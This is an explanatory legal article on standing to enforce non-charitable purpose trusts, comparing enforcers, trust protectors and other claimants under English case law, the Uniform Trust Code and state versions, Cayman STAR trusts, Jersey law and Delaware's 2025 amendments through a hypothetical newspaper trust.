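# Who can enforce a purpose trust: enforcers, trust protectors and standing to sue

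## What a purpose trust is and why it needs someone to enforce it

A purpose trust holds property for a stated aim instead of for particular people. Settlors, the people who create trusts, have used them to tend graves, feed horses and put up monuments, and some now use them to own companies. In 2018 a Delaware purpose trust became the owner of Organically Grown Company, an Oregon distributor of organic produce, so that the company's mission would outlast its founders, as Gary recounts in *The Oregon Stewardship Trust*. If a trustee mismanages a trust set up for particular people, those people can sue. A purpose trust has no such people, so someone else needs the right to sue, and for most of the history of trust law nobody had it.

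### The beneficiary's right to sue

A settlor hands property to a trustee and sets the terms on which the trustee must hold and use it, usually in a document called the trust deed. Most trusts also have beneficiaries, the people for whose benefit the trustee holds the property.

If the owner of a newspaper transfers all of its shares to two trustees to hold for her children, the trustees become the registered owners. They can vote the shares, choose the directors and sell the shares. Their position differs from ordinary ownership because the children can go to court to enforce the trust. According to Wilde (2023), in *Re Denley*, a study of a case discussed below, beneficiaries can ask the court to make the trustees carry out the trust, to stop a misuse of the property before it happens, or to appoint new trustees. After a breach they can also claim compensation and trace misapplied property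 into other hands.

English judges treat these rights as essential to a trust. In *Armitage v Nurse*, a case about clauses that excuse trustees from liability, the Court of Appeal said, "If the beneficiaries have no rights enforceable against the trustees there are no trusts". A trust deed can reduce a trustee's duties considerably, but cannot remove the duty to act honestly and in good faith, or the beneficiaries' power to enforce it. Beneficiaries automatically have standing, which is the legal right to bring a particular claim.

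### What goes missing when the trust serves an aim

If the owner instead has no children and tells the trustees to hold the shares "to keep the newspaper independent", she has tried to make a non-charitable purpose trust, unless the law counts that aim as charitable.

Some years later the trustees sell the newspaper to a rich buyer who wants a mouthpiece. The sale breaks the terms of the trust, but it is hard to say who can sue. Readers and reporters lose something they valued, but the trustees were not holding the newspaper for them. Only those with rights under the trust have standing, and "not every Tom, Dick, or Mary who might like to see it carried out", as the trusts scholar James Penner puts it in a passage Wilde quotes. The founder may be dead. If the trust were charitable, the attorney general could sue on the public's behalf, but no official has that role for a private purpose.

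The example resembles real arrangements. The Spectator's *Newspaper Trusts* (1952) listed *The Times*, the *Manchester Guardian*, *The Economist*, the *Observer* and the *Spectator* itself among the papers with safeguards against a wealthy but irresponsible purchaser.

The founder could name beneficiaries to enforce the trust, but they might also be able to end it. Where a settlor states a purpose that is meant to benefit a particular person, English courts presume a trust for that person and treat the purpose as only a motive. In *Re Osoba*, a father left money to train his daughter "up to university grade", and the court gave her all of it although she had finished her education. Under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, adult beneficiaries of sound mind who together own the whole benefit can also agree to end the trust and take the property, whatever the settlor wanted. So children who could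 sue to keep the newspaper independent could also end the trust and sell the newspaper. A settlor who chooses a purpose trust to prevent this also gives up the beneficiaries who would normally sue to enforce it.

### The common-law objection

The objection goes back to *Morice v Bishop of Durham*. Ann Cracherode, who died in 1802, left about £30,000 for the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. Her cousins sued to overturn the gift. In 1804 the judge, Sir William Grant, held that benevolence and liberality were broader than charity, and that any trust other than a charity needed a definite object: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the Court can decree performance." The money went to her next of kin. Lord Eldon upheld the decision in 1805. He reasoned that a court must be able to correct bad administration, and even carry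 out the trust itself if the trustee dies, and that it can do neither if the purpose is too vague to judge the trustee's conduct against. Under the case, a drafter must therefore provide both someone who can sue and a standard that a judge can apply.

The leading modern case is *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts* (1952). The Astor family's settlement of shares in the *Observer* directed the trustees to spend money on, among other things, good relations between nations and the independence and integrity of newspapers. Mr Justice Roxburgh held these trusts void because nobody could enforce them and because they were uncertain. He found it hard to picture a duty in equity that nobody can enforce, and he disliked the prospect of large private funds "which no court and no department of state can control".

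The Spectator described the litigation as a friendly action, brought in the principal founder's lifetime to put the trust's validity beyond doubt. No one was accusing the trustees of wrongdoing. The magazine reported that only the provision for spending the profits failed, while the trustees' powers and the continuity of the trust survived, and it thought the defect easy to repair. But the courts became stricter about purpose trusts in general. The Privy Council said in *Leahy v Attorney-General of New South Wales* (1959) that a purpose or object cannot sue. In *Re Endacott* (1960), the Court of Appeal struck down a gift for "some useful memorial to myself" and refused to add to the few purposes that earlier judges had allowed.

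### Default takers as stand-in plaintiffs

Those few purposes are monuments and graves, particular animals and, probably, private religious ceremonies for the dead. Lawyers call them trusts of imperfect obligation. When the painter J. M. W. Turner left money for a monument to himself in St Paul's Cathedral, the judge in *Trimmer v Danby* (1856) doubted that anyone could compel the executors to build it, but said the court would see it done if they wished to go ahead.

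Judges sometimes tried to hold the trustee to that choice. *Pettingall v Pettingall* (1842) concerned £50 a year for the upkeep of a dead man's favourite black mare, and *Re Thompson* (1934) concerned a legacy to promote fox-hunting. In both cases, the court released the money only after the trustee gave an undertaking, a formal promise to carry out the purpose. The court also left the default taker, the person who receives the property if the purpose fails or ends, free to return and complain if the trustee broke the promise. In *Re Thompson* the default taker was Trinity Hall, a Cambridge college, which stood to receive the rest of the estate.

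Wilde (2022) argues in *Trusts of imperfect obligation* that this is not enforcement, although some judges and scholars have called it that. The courts never spelled out what the default taker could ask for. Having said that they would not order a trustee to perform such a trust, they could hardly use the undertaking to do so. If the trustee broke the undertaking, the court would more likely declare the trust at an end and hand over the property. The wording in *Re Thompson* let the college apply if the trustee spent the legacy on something else, but it did not obviously cover a trustee who spent nothing. Most executors also settle an estate without going to court, so there is usually no undertaking.

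The deeper problem is the default taker's motive, since every pound spent on the mare is a pound the default taker will not get. Morris (2020), in *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On*, takes this point from an earlier scholar, L. McKay, but also notes that the default taker in *Pettingall* had a financial reason to watch for misapplied money. Both points hold because the default taker's incentive depends on what the trustee has done wrong. A default taker will object to theft, or to money going to the wrong cause, because both reduce what is left, but has no financial reason to object when a trustee neglects the purpose, and may even welcome it. If the newspaper founder's nephew is to receive the shares when the trust fails, he gains most by suing to prove that it has failed, because he can then sell them to the buyer the founder feared.

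Wilde accepts that some relatives do want the monument built, for sentimental reasons. But the default taker may be impossible to identify, or may be the trustee. Wilde thinks performance depends mostly on the trustee's honesty, backed by the criminal law of theft. The police will not pursue a trustee who puts the monument up in the wrong cemetery.

North American law reached a similar result. Some American courts let a willing trustee carry out what they called an honorary trust. If the trustee did not, Gary explains, the people entitled to the settlor's estate could petition the court and obtain the property, leaving nothing for the purpose. According to Gillen's *A Proposal for Flexibility in Private and Public Express Trust Enforcement* (2016), perpetuities statutes in several Canadian provinces save trusts for specific non-charitable purposes only by turning them into powers, which the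 trustee may decline to use. Newer statutes in many places go further and provide for an enforcer, a person whom the trust deed or a court appoints to see that the trustees carry out the purpose.

### People who benefit from the purpose

In *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969), the people who might sue to enforce the trust had a stronger motive. In 1936 H. H. Martyn & Co., a Cheltenham manufacturer, put land in trust as a sports ground, primarily for its employees. The land was to go to the local hospital if too few employees subscribed twopence a week, if they stopped needing the ground, or if the company went into liquidation. Decades later the trustees asked the court whether these provisions were valid. Only the employees' representative defended the sports-ground trust. The company argued for an outcome that would return the land to it, while the hospital's managers argued that the trust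 was void and the gift to the hospital valid.

Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust. He reasoned that the old objection applies to abstract or impersonal purposes, whereas this trust benefited identifiable people who could sue. A court could forbid the trustees to misuse the land and order them to let the employees in. Unlike a default taker, the employees benefited when the trustees carried out the trust.

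The scope of the decision is disputed. Wilde argues that the trust was an ordinary one whose beneficiaries, the employees, had a right to use land, and that on the best view of the cases no court has ever specifically relied on the decision to uphold a non-charitable purpose trust. Morris goes further and thinks the judge was wrong to give the employees standing. Goff referred to people who benefit "indirectly", which might include a newspaper's readers, but he excluded benefits too indirect or intangible to give anyone standing and did not say where the line fell.

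Wilde tests the wide reading of *Denley* with a trust to persuade the people of Reading of the merits of a political viewpoint. A sympathetic election candidate would benefit indirectly but might never hear of the trust, and candidates for different seats would each want the money spent in their own. The newspaper trust has the same difficulty, because the paper's reporters and readers have no right to use anything and would disagree about what independence requires. *Denley* helps where a purpose gives something concrete to a clearly defined group, which a newspaper's independence does not do.

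### Suing the trustees and suing the company

When a trust controls a company, people use "enforcing the trust" for two different lawsuits.

Suppose the newspaper's constitution forbids its board to dismiss the editor without the trustees' consent, and the board dismisses her anyway. The trustees can sue the company because they hold the shares and the veto. The argument will be about company law and the wording of the veto, and the trust's lack of beneficiaries won't affect the claim.

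Suppose instead that the trustees let the dismissal pass, or consent to it in return for seats on the board. They are now the wrongdoers and will not sue themselves, so someone else must bring a claim against them under trust law for neglecting the purpose or using their powers for something else. A purpose trust has no natural plaintiff for this claim, and if nobody can hold the trustees to account, even the strongest veto does little to protect the purpose. Winning the claim may revive the one against the company, because new trustees could then bring it. But standing to sue the trustees does not by itself give anyone the right to sue the company.

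Relatives attacked the gift in *Morice*, and the court in *Astor* and *Denley* had to decide whether a trust was valid, so none of these famous cases is an example of either suit. They are good authority on why a trust needs a plaintiff, but they contain much less about how a court would handle a claim over a neglected purpose.

### Four tests for a purpose trust

Trustees can be held to a purpose in practice only if the trust meets four conditions. If it fails any one of them, the purpose depends on the trustees' goodwill.

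1. Someone has standing to sue the trustees. A person who merely cares about the purpose does not have it at common law, so it must come from a statute, from the trust deed where the law gives effect to it, or from a court.

2. That person can learn what happened. Trustees must tell an adult beneficiary that the trust exists. It is much harder to extend that duty to people who benefit only at a distance, and a person who sees no accounts or minutes will not know that the trustees have a decision to answer for.

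3. That person can afford to sue and wants to. Somebody has to pay the lawyers, and the plaintiff should lose something, if only a duty honourably done, when the purpose goes unserved. Default takers usually fail here.

4. The trustees have committed a breach that a court will recognise and can remedy. "Independent" has to mean something a judge can apply to a particular sale or dismissal. The judge must also be able to make an order that serves the purpose, such as blocking the sale or replacing the trustees. If the only order available hands the shares to the default taker, the plaintiff can win the case and the newspaper will still lose its protection.

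## Finding out who the statute allows to sue

An enforcer's rights come from the trust deed and the statute that created the office. A beneficiary can also rely on the common law, but *Non charitable purpose trusts in the Channel Islands* (Heape, 2008) describes an enforcer as "merely a creature of statute". Anyone drafting a purpose trust, or suing under one, therefore has to find the statute that governs it and identify everyone that statute allows to sue.

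### The Uniform Trust Code

Many American states have based their trust statutes on the *Uniform Trust Code*, a model law that the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws approved in 2000. Delaware has its own statute.

Section 409 of the code covers trusts for non-charitable purposes other than the care of animals. Under section 409(2), such a trust "may be enforced by a person appointed in the terms of the trust". If the terms appoint nobody, the court may appoint someone to enforce it. So if the newspaper's founder named a retired editor as enforcer, the editor can sue when the trustees sell to the rich buyer. If she named nobody, a court has to appoint someone first.

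Under the code, the founder can use the deed to choose the governing law of a state that has no other connection with the trust. The trustees may run the trust somewhere else, and that place usually determines which court hears a claim. A judge in one state may therefore have to apply another state's rule on enforcers.

Section 110 also gives the enforcer the rights of a "qualified beneficiary", the code's term for a beneficiary whom trustees must keep informed. A comment on the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Make Technical Amendments to the Maine Uniform Trust Code* describes these beneficiaries as a narrow group, which section 110 widens.

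Most of these rights concern information. The trustees must send the enforcer an annual report. A trustee who wants to resign without going to court must give 30 days' notice. The trustees must also tell the enforcer about any plan to divide the trust or combine it with another, and give at least 60 days' notice before moving its administration to another state or country. If the enforcer objects to the move in time, the trustees need the court's approval. If the trust has no trustee left and the deed provides no successor, the qualified beneficiaries can choose one by unanimous agreement. An enforcer who was the only person with those rights could choose alone.

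An enforcer can also ask the court to remove a trustee. The grounds in section 706 include a serious breach of trust, a lack of cooperation that substantially impairs the trust's administration, and a persistent failure to run the trust effectively. A serious breach can be one flagrant act or a series of smaller ones. The commissioners single out trustees who fail to keep beneficiaries informed, because that failure may hide a more serious breach. While the request is pending, the court can forbid the trustees to take particular steps, or it can give some of their functions to someone else. For the newspaper, a temporary order could matter more than the removal, because it can stop the sale before the buyer owns the shares. The court can also award legal fees.

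Section 110 probably lets an enforcer seek a trustee's removal under section 706, but there is some doubt. In a comment, the commissioners describe an enforcer's rights under section 110 as being "for the purpose of receiving notices and providing consents". A trustee could cite that phrase to argue that an enforcer is not a "beneficiary" who can seek removal. That argument looks weak because the text of section 110 has no such limit, and the right to enforce a trust under section 409(2) would mean little without remedies. A drafter can avoid the dispute by listing the enforcer's remedies in the deed.

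The power to give consents also carries a risk. Under section 111, the people whose consent a court-approved settlement would need can instead make a binding agreement out of court, including one that approves a trustee's report or settles a trustee's liability. In a purpose trust, those people would probably include the enforcer. The agreement cannot violate a material purpose of the trust, but an enforcer who is close to the trustees could still give up a good claim against them.

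The deed can also reduce an enforcer's rights, because most of the code's rules are defaults. In Maine, for example, a settlor can alter the trustees' duty to inform and report, with some exceptions, according to another comment from the Maine Legislature. A claimant should check the deed before relying on a right to see the accounts.

### How the states vary

Massachusetts, Maine and Arizona have each enacted section 409 under the model's title, *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, with the same rule on who may enforce the trust. They differ on how long the trust may last. The model text limits enforcement to 21 years, but the commissioners bracketed the number so that states could choose another. Arizona chose ninety years from the trust's creation. The Massachusetts and Maine sections contain no limit, but another rule on how long trusts may last could still apply.

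If the founder set up her trust in 2026, an enforcer could sue until 2047 in a state that kept the 21-year limit, and until 2116 in Arizona. After that, even an enforcer named in the deed would have no claim.

New Hampshire lets more people sue. Under its section 409, which Counsel Stack publishes, a trustee, a trust advisor, a trust protector or a person appointed under the terms of the trust may enforce it. A trust protector is someone other than the trustee who holds powers over the trust, such as a veto. A protector appointed only to approve new trustees could apparently sue over the sale of the newspaper in New Hampshire, but in Massachusetts they would first have to show that the deed also made them an enforcer. New Hampshire's court can appoint an enforcer "if no person is so appointed", but it is unclear whether that covers a trust whose protector refuses to sue.

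The subsection containing the enforcer's rights also varies by state. It is section 110(b) in the model code but subsection (c) in Massachusetts and Minnesota, according to the texts from PocketLaw and the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes. In the *Maine Revised Statutes*, it is subsection 1-A. A lawyer who looks up subsection (b) in Massachusetts or Minnesota will find a rule about charities.

Oregon extends the same rights to the enforcer of a stewardship trust, in a section that PocketLaw also reproduces. Utah's section 409, in Counsel Stack's copy, has no paragraph on enforcers and refers to another section instead. Pennsylvania amended its enforcement paragraph in 2024, according to Counsel Stack's legislative history, so older copies are out of date.

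### Questions the code leaves open

Section 409(2) allows an enforcer to sue but does not require it, and section 110 adds rights but no duty. An enforcer who does nothing while the trustees sell the newspaper has probably not violated either section. If the founder wants the enforcer to have a duty to act, she should put one in the deed.

The founder herself may be unable to sue to enforce the trust. Section 405(c) allows the settlor of a charitable trust to do so, but section 409 has no equivalent, and a court could easily infer that the drafters meant to leave out settlors of purpose trusts. Section 706 does allow any settlor to ask the court to remove a trustee, but the commissioners add that this does not entitle the settlor to an annual report or other information. So the founder can try to remove the trustees for selling the newspaper, but they may not have to tell her about the sale.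 She can avoid the problem by naming herself as enforcer, which section 409 does not forbid, although that only helps while she is alive.

Section 409(2) does not mention co-trustees either, but they have a stronger basis for suing. Under section 703(g), each trustee must take reasonable care to prevent a co-trustee from committing a serious breach and to compel a co-trustee to put one right. A dissenting trustee who lets a serious breach pass may be personally liable. Reading section 409(2) as a complete list that excludes co-trustees, though arguable, would stop trustees from performing their duty under section 703(g). However, a deed can modify section 703, and a co-trustee's right to sue is no use when all the trustees agree on the breach.

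People who care about the purpose, such as the newspaper's reporters, have the least support in the statute. Section 408 lets a person with an interest in an animal's welfare ask the court to appoint an enforcer for a trust that supports the animal. Section 409, which covers purpose trusts, has no such provision. The commissioners wrote that much of their comment on animal trusts also applies to purpose trusts, so the reporters can argue by analogy that they too may ask the court to appoint an enforcer. That argument does not give them a right to sue the trustees directly.

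### The Cayman Islands: only enforcers may sue

The Cayman Islands' *Trusts Law (2020 Revision)* (2020) contains a separate regime called STAR, short for Special Trusts (Alternative Regime). It applies only if a written deed declares that it does. A STAR trust can serve people, purposes or both, and only its enforcers have standing to enforce it. They hold office under the deed or by court order. Beneficiaries have no standing unless they are also enforcers.

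The rule also appears in the 2021 Revision, according to an article on Mondaq, a website that republishes legal commentary. The article adds that STAR trusts often appeal to settlors who want to limit what their relatives learn about their wealth.

Walkers' *Cayman Islands STAR Trusts* (2024) describes a case in which Mr Justice Kawaley applied the rule. He had made an assumption about the beneficiaries' role in the case from their status as beneficiaries, but concluded that it had no proper basis because the enforcer was responsible for enforcing the trust.

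The statute makes an exception for a co-trustee or successor trustee who enforces another trustee's duties. If the newspaper's trustees retired after a bad sale, their replacements could sue them.

Unless their appointment limits them, STAR enforcers can sue, inspect trust documents and seek remedies against trustees and third parties, just like a beneficiary of an ordinary trust. The deed can make enforcement either a right or a duty. Unless there is evidence of a contrary intention, the enforcer is a fiduciary, someone legally bound to use a power loyally and for its proper purpose. A trustee or another enforcer can sue an enforcer who neglects that duty.

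Because nobody else can take the enforcer's place, the statute pressures trustees to keep the office filled. A trustee must apply to the court within 30 days if the trust has no enforcer of full capacity who either is a beneficiary or has a duty to enforce and is fit and willing to do so. An enforcer who is not a beneficiary and has a right but no duty to sue is therefore not enough. A trustee who knowingly fails to apply commits an offence and faces a fine of $10,000. It is a more serious offence, punishable by up to five years in prison, to accept property for a STAR trust without taking steps to ensure that the settlor understands who will have standing.

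Another section might let outsiders challenge a trustee's decision. A Cayman court can set aside a decision if the trustee overlooked something relevant, or considered something irrelevant, and would otherwise have acted differently. The enforcer of a purpose trust may apply, as may anyone else with the court's permission. The applicant does not have to prove a breach of trust. It is uncertain whether this could help a reporter who has no standing under STAR, because setting aside a trustee's decision looks much like enforcing the trust.

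### Jersey: no enforcer clause, no trust

Under the Trusts (Jersey) Law 1984, a non-charitable purpose trust is valid only if the deed provides for appointing an enforcer, and for appointing a new one whenever there is none. The deed does not have to name anyone. Heape, writing about a Guernsey bill modelled on Jersey's law, thought invalidity too drastic a penalty because the court could appoint an enforcer anyway. He preferred the Cayman approach of making the trustee apply for one.

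A Jersey enforcer has a duty to enforce the purpose and cannot also be a trustee. An enforcer's resignation has no effect if it is given to help a breach of trust. The trustees must take steps to fill a vacancy, and must ask the court to replace an enforcer who is unfit or refuses to act. Heape criticised the law for allowing a trustee's associate to be the enforcer and for relying on trustees to act against an enforcer who is failing to act against them. He compared this reliance to expecting a company to dismiss its auditor for being too lenient, and suggested that enforcers should have to rotate after a fixed period.

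Jersey allows more people to sue than the Cayman Islands does. The attorney general, a trustee, the enforcer or a beneficiary can apply to the court without permission, and anyone else can apply with the court's permission. The founder and the reporters would both need that permission, though Heape notes that Guernsey gives settlors standing. Gillen has proposed a rule close to Jersey's for Canada, under which courts could grant standing to enforce any express trust unless the settlor had indicated otherwise.

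The wider list can cause disputes about who can enforce the trust. Heape's example is a trust "for the cultural education of my grandchildren" that names an enforcer. If a court treats it as a trust for the grandchildren, they can sue and the enforcer may have no role. If the court treats it as a purpose trust, the enforcer can sue, but it is unclear whether the grandchildren can. Under STAR the enforcer has standing in both cases.

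A Jersey enforcer can ask for the trust's accounts, unless the deed provides otherwise. But the trustees do not have to reveal their deliberations or the reasons for their decisions unless the deed or the court requires it. The newspaper's enforcer might learn that the trustees sold the shares, and for how much, but not why.

The *Trusts (Jersey) Amendment Law 2026* came into force on 20 March 2026, according to Walkers' *Jersey trust law update* (2026). It left the enforcer rules unchanged but limited beneficiaries' right to end a trust. Previously, adult beneficiaries who all agreed could require the trustee to end the trust, much as they can in England. They can no longer do so if the deed also provides for the use of trust property for a purpose. The founder could therefore name her children as beneficiaries of a trust that also has the newspaper's independence as a purpose. The children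 could then sue, but they could not require the trustee to end the trust and divide the shares.

### The claimants compared

The table shows who can sue the trustees in each place. The state entries cover only section 409, and other sections of a state's trust code may give rights to settlors and co-trustees.

| Jurisdiction | Named enforcer | Court appointee | Settlor | Interested person | Co-trustee |
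|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code | Yes, for 21 years or the period the state chooses | If the deed appoints nobody | Can seek a trustee's removal | No express right | Yes, with a duty to act on a serious breach |
| Massachusetts | Yes | If the deed appoints nobody | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Maine | Yes | If the deed appoints nobody | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
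| Arizona | Yes, for 90 years | If the deed appoints nobody | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| New Hampshire | Yes, and so can a trust protector or advisor | If the deed appoints nobody | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Cayman Islands (STAR) | Yes | Yes | Only if appointed as enforcer | Only if appointed as enforcer | Yes |
| Jersey | Yes, with a duty to enforce | Yes, if the trust is valid | With the court's permission | With the court's permission | Yes |

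### The same deed under each statute

Suppose the founder's deed transfers the shares to two trustees "to keep the newspaper independent" and does not mention an enforcer. Both trustees now want to sell to the rich buyer. The founder is alive and objects.

Under the Uniform Trust Code, the trust is valid but has no enforcer. The founder can ask the court to remove the trustees and to block the sale in the meantime. For any other claim, the court would first have to appoint an enforcer. In Massachusetts, Maine and Arizona, section 409 also leaves the trust without an enforcer, and the founder would need to check whether the state kept the settlor's right to seek removal. New Hampshire allows a trustee to enforce the trust, but both trustees support the sale, so she would again need the court to appoint an enforcer.

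In the Cayman Islands the result depends on whether the deed contains the STAR declaration. If it doesn't, the trust is an ordinary one and probably fails for lack of a beneficiary, as the trusts in *Astor* did. If it does, the trust is valid, but the founder cannot enforce it or ask for an enforcer under the STAR rules, because only a trustee or an existing enforcer may apply for one. The trustees must apply within 30 days, but two trustees determined to sell might risk the $10,000 fine for failing to do so. Her best protection is that a STAR trust must normally have a licensed trust company as a trustee, and such a company could lose more than the fine by committing an offence.

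In Jersey the trust is invalid, and the trustees hold the shares for the founder. She can stop the sale because the shares are hers again, but nothing then requires them to be used to protect the newspaper's independence. If she had died, the shares would go to her estate, and her heirs could sell them to the same buyer. One more sentence in the deed could have avoided this by allowing the local journalists' union to appoint an enforcer and fill any later vacancy. The trust would then be valid even before the union chose anyone, and the trustees would have to make sure that the union appointed someone.

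## Applying Delaware's enforcer rules

Section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code governs purpose trusts. The Delaware General Assembly rewrote that section in 2025 through *House Bill No. 103*, which the governor signed on 21 August. Plural Policy's *HB 103* (2025) records no votes against the bill in either chamber. According to the summary there, the bill aims to bring Delaware into line with modern purpose trust statutes elsewhere.

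The paragraph numbers below, (1) to (8), are from the published code, which Counsel Stack reproduces. The Act labels the same subsections (a) to (h). The new rules apply to trusts "whenever created", so anyone relying on a Delaware deed from 2018 has to read the deed alongside the new rules.

Suppose the newspaper's founder chooses Delaware law. Paragraph (1) allows any declared purpose that is "not impossible of attainment", and the section, unlike the Uniform Trust Code, has no 21-year limit. Under paragraph (4), her trustees may use the trust property only for its intended purpose.

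### Who may sue and who may ask for an enforcer

Under paragraph (3), an enforcer is a person the deed appoints to enforce the trust. If the deed appoints nobody, or the last enforcer is no longer willing and able to serve, the Court of Chancery can appoint someone. This court hears Delaware's trust and company disputes without a jury.

The person who creates a purpose trust, the settlor, can also sue to enforce it under section 3303(b), in the Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions*. She can designate others to sue as well, including people not yet born, such as future grandchildren. The right predates the 2025 changes, since the same wording appears in the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 42*, an Act of 2015. It is broader than the one in the Uniform Trust Code, which expressly lets the settlor of a purpose trust seek only a trustee's removal. But section 3303(b) does not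 mention the settlor's heirs or executors, so they may not inherit the right.

A reporter at the newspaper is in a weaker position. A person whose interest in the purpose goes beyond that of the general public may petition the court to appoint or remove an enforcer. If the reporter's petition succeeds, she can sue the trustees only if the court appoints her as enforcer. Otherwise the new enforcer decides whether to sue. The deed can remove this right to petition.

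Paragraph (3) also allows a deed to give "the enforcer or some other person" exclusive standing, so that nobody else can sue to enforce the trust's terms. Read literally, "some other person" would let a deed appoint a retired editor as enforcer but give the only right to sue to a friend of the trustees. The editor would then lack the main power of her office, and it is unclear whether the friend would count as an enforcer and owe an enforcer's duties. A drafter who wants exclusive standing should give it to the enforcer and every successor in that office. If the clause names only the editor, the trustees could argue after her death that her successor cannot sue.

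### What the 2025 Act changed

The earlier text, in the Delaware Code's *Trust for other noncharitable purposes* (2020), had four short subsections. The table compares them with the current ones.

| Matter | Before 21 August 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Person who enforces the trust | Appointed by the deed or, failing that, by the court | The same, with the title "enforcer" |
| Petition by an interested person | To appoint a person to enforce the trust, or "to remove that person" | To appoint an enforcer, or to remove anyone nominated or serving, unless the deed provides otherwise |
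| Exclusive standing | Not mentioned | The deed may grant it |
| People who receive payments | Not mentioned | Not beneficiaries on that ground alone, unless the deed provides otherwise |
| Enforcer's duties | Not mentioned | Fiduciary, unless the deed provides otherwise |
| Delaware's jurisdiction over the enforcer | Not mentioned | Follows from accepting the appointment |
| Settlements and modifications out of court | Not mentioned | Possible without a beneficiary, but each serving enforcer takes part, unless the deed provides otherwise |

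The Act widened the right to petition but also made that right easier to remove. Under the old text, "that person" might have meant only someone the court had appointed, which would have protected an enforcer named in the deed. The new text covers both kinds of enforcer. Before 2025, a drafter who wanted to bar petitions had to rely on section 3303(a), which lets a deed restrict or eliminate general rules of trust law, but section 3556 itself now allows the deed to bar them.

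The Act covers existing trusts, so it may have changed the legal position of people who took office years ago. If a 2018 deed made the editor an enforcer without mentioning her duties, she became a fiduciary in August 2025 unless she already was one. It is less clear whether she also submitted to Delaware's jurisdiction. Under paragraph (6), accepting the appointment has that effect, but she accepted before the rule existed.

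### People who receive money from the trust

Suppose the newspaper trust pays for a yearly fellowship in investigative reporting. Under paragraph (2), the fellows do not become beneficiaries merely because they receive the money. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a law firm's client alert, explains that this lets settlors make such payments without giving the recipients a beneficiary's right to demand accounts or standing to interfere with the purpose. The firm adds that the rule may also affect state income tax.

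The rule covers people whose only basis for claiming to be beneficiaries is that they received payments. If the deed promised a particular reporter $20,000 a year, she could argue that the promise made her a beneficiary.

In *Paul Capital Advisors, LLC, et al. v. John A. Stahl, et al*, Vice Chancellor Glasscock (2022) had already taken a strict approach to standing in a Delaware case about ordinary trusts. By his account, a private equity firm and its funds were entitled to up to $550 million from the sale of assets held in nine trusts, but the trust agreements named only the company that had set up the trusts as beneficiary. When the sale produced too little cash, the firm and its funds asked the court to remove the trust adviser. Glasscock held that they were not beneficiaries, had no standing to ask, and would have to sue on their contracts instead. He relied on the words of the trust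 agreements, and noted that sophisticated parties with lawyers could have written them differently.

Paragraph (2) weakens enforcement because, by default, it leaves the fellows with no right to sue, even though they benefit directly and would notice if the money stopped. In *Denley*, by contrast, the judge thought the employees could enforce the trust because they benefited directly enough from the sports ground. A founder who wants the fellows to watch the trustees can give them the right to petition for a new enforcer.

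### The enforcer's duties and access to information

Paragraph (5) makes an enforcer a fiduciary when using the powers of the office, unless the deed provides otherwise. Delaware has the same default for trust protectors. If the buyer offers the editor a well-paid column to keep quiet about the sale, she breaches her duty of loyalty by accepting. If the deed makes her role non-fiduciary, she may have no such duty. Either way, an enforcer who accepts the office while living in Texas cannot use her residence to avoid a Delaware lawsuit about the trust.

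The Act also added enforcers to three definitions elsewhere in title 12:

- "Fiduciary" now includes an enforcer who acts as one, and "nonfiduciary" includes an enforcer who does not. Many general rules on trusts use these terms.
- "Officeholder" now includes every enforcer. An enforcer therefore has a statutory way to resign, and section 3327 lets the court remove an enforcer for a breach of trust, unfitness or several other reasons. The same section lets one officeholder ask the court to remove another, so the editor can seek the removal of a trustee.
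- "Trustee", in the part of the code on liability, now includes enforcers. Morris Nichols lists the subjects of that part, which include damages, legal fees and time limits for claims, and calls the definition "a bit of a misnomer".

The first definition also affects what the editor can find out. Section 3317 requires a trust's fiduciaries and non-fiduciaries to keep one another reasonably informed, but only on request and only as far as the others need the information to perform their duties. This is weaker protection than the annual report an enforcer receives under the Uniform Trust Code, because the editor has to know there is something to ask about. If her role is non-fiduciary, the trustees might also argue that she has no duties to perform and so needs no information.

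Section 3317 also provides that a person who requests and receives information has no duty to monitor whoever supplied it. That makes sense for two trustees with separate jobs, but it fits badly with an enforcer, whose job is to watch the trustees. The deed can change these rules, and it should require the trustees to send the enforcer the accounts and minutes without being asked, and require the enforcer to read them.

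### Settling claims and changing the trust out of court

Delaware has two ways to resolve trust matters without a judge. Under section 3338, the people with a stake in a matter can sign a settlement agreement that interprets the deed, approves the trustees' accounts or settles a trustee's liability. Under section 3342, the settlor, the serving fiduciaries and the beneficiaries can rewrite the deed by written consent or written non-objection.

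Both procedures were awkward for a trust without beneficiaries. Paragraph (7) removes the need for a beneficiary. Under paragraph (8), each serving enforcer is an "interested person" for a settlement, and a modification needs each serving enforcer's written consent or non-objection. "Interested person" here means someone whose agreement may be necessary, not someone who may petition for an enforcer. According to Morris Nichols, the changes save the time and expense of going to court.

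Delaware's rules also let the enforcer agree to give up the purpose. Section 3541, in the Delaware Code's *Trusts* chapter, allows a change of purpose only through section 3342 or by court order under section 3541's own narrow terms. A section 3342 modification is valid even if it violates a material purpose of the trust. While the founder is alive, she, the trustees and the editor can therefore agree, without a judge's approval, to drop the newspaper's independence and sell the shares to the rich buyer. The editor can always refuse, because a fiduciary has no duty to consent to a modification and, except for wilful misconduct, no liability for withholding consent.

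This route is unavailable after the founder dies, because section 3342 requires every settlor's agreement. It could stay available much longer if a company set up the trust, since a company does not die. Settlement agreements are still possible after the founder's death. They cannot violate a material purpose if she is not a party, but the editor could still use one to approve misleading accounts or release the trustees from a claim for neglect. It is arguable whether releasing them from liability for a forbidden sale would violate a material purpose.

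A vacancy is a more serious problem because paragraph (8) requires the enforcer's agreement only "if 1 or more enforcers are serving", and paragraph (7) removes the need for a beneficiary in any case. If the editor dies and nobody has replaced her, the founder and the trustees may be able to rewrite the purpose by themselves. The deed can prevent this by requiring an enforcer's consent to every change and forbidding changes while the office is empty. A founder who never wants the purpose rewritten by agreement can exclude section 3342.

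### What the 2026 Act added

The governor signed another trust Act, the Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill 297* (2026), on 23 July 2026. It changed several related rules but did not amend section 3556. The changes again apply to trusts regardless of when they were created. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) sets them out.

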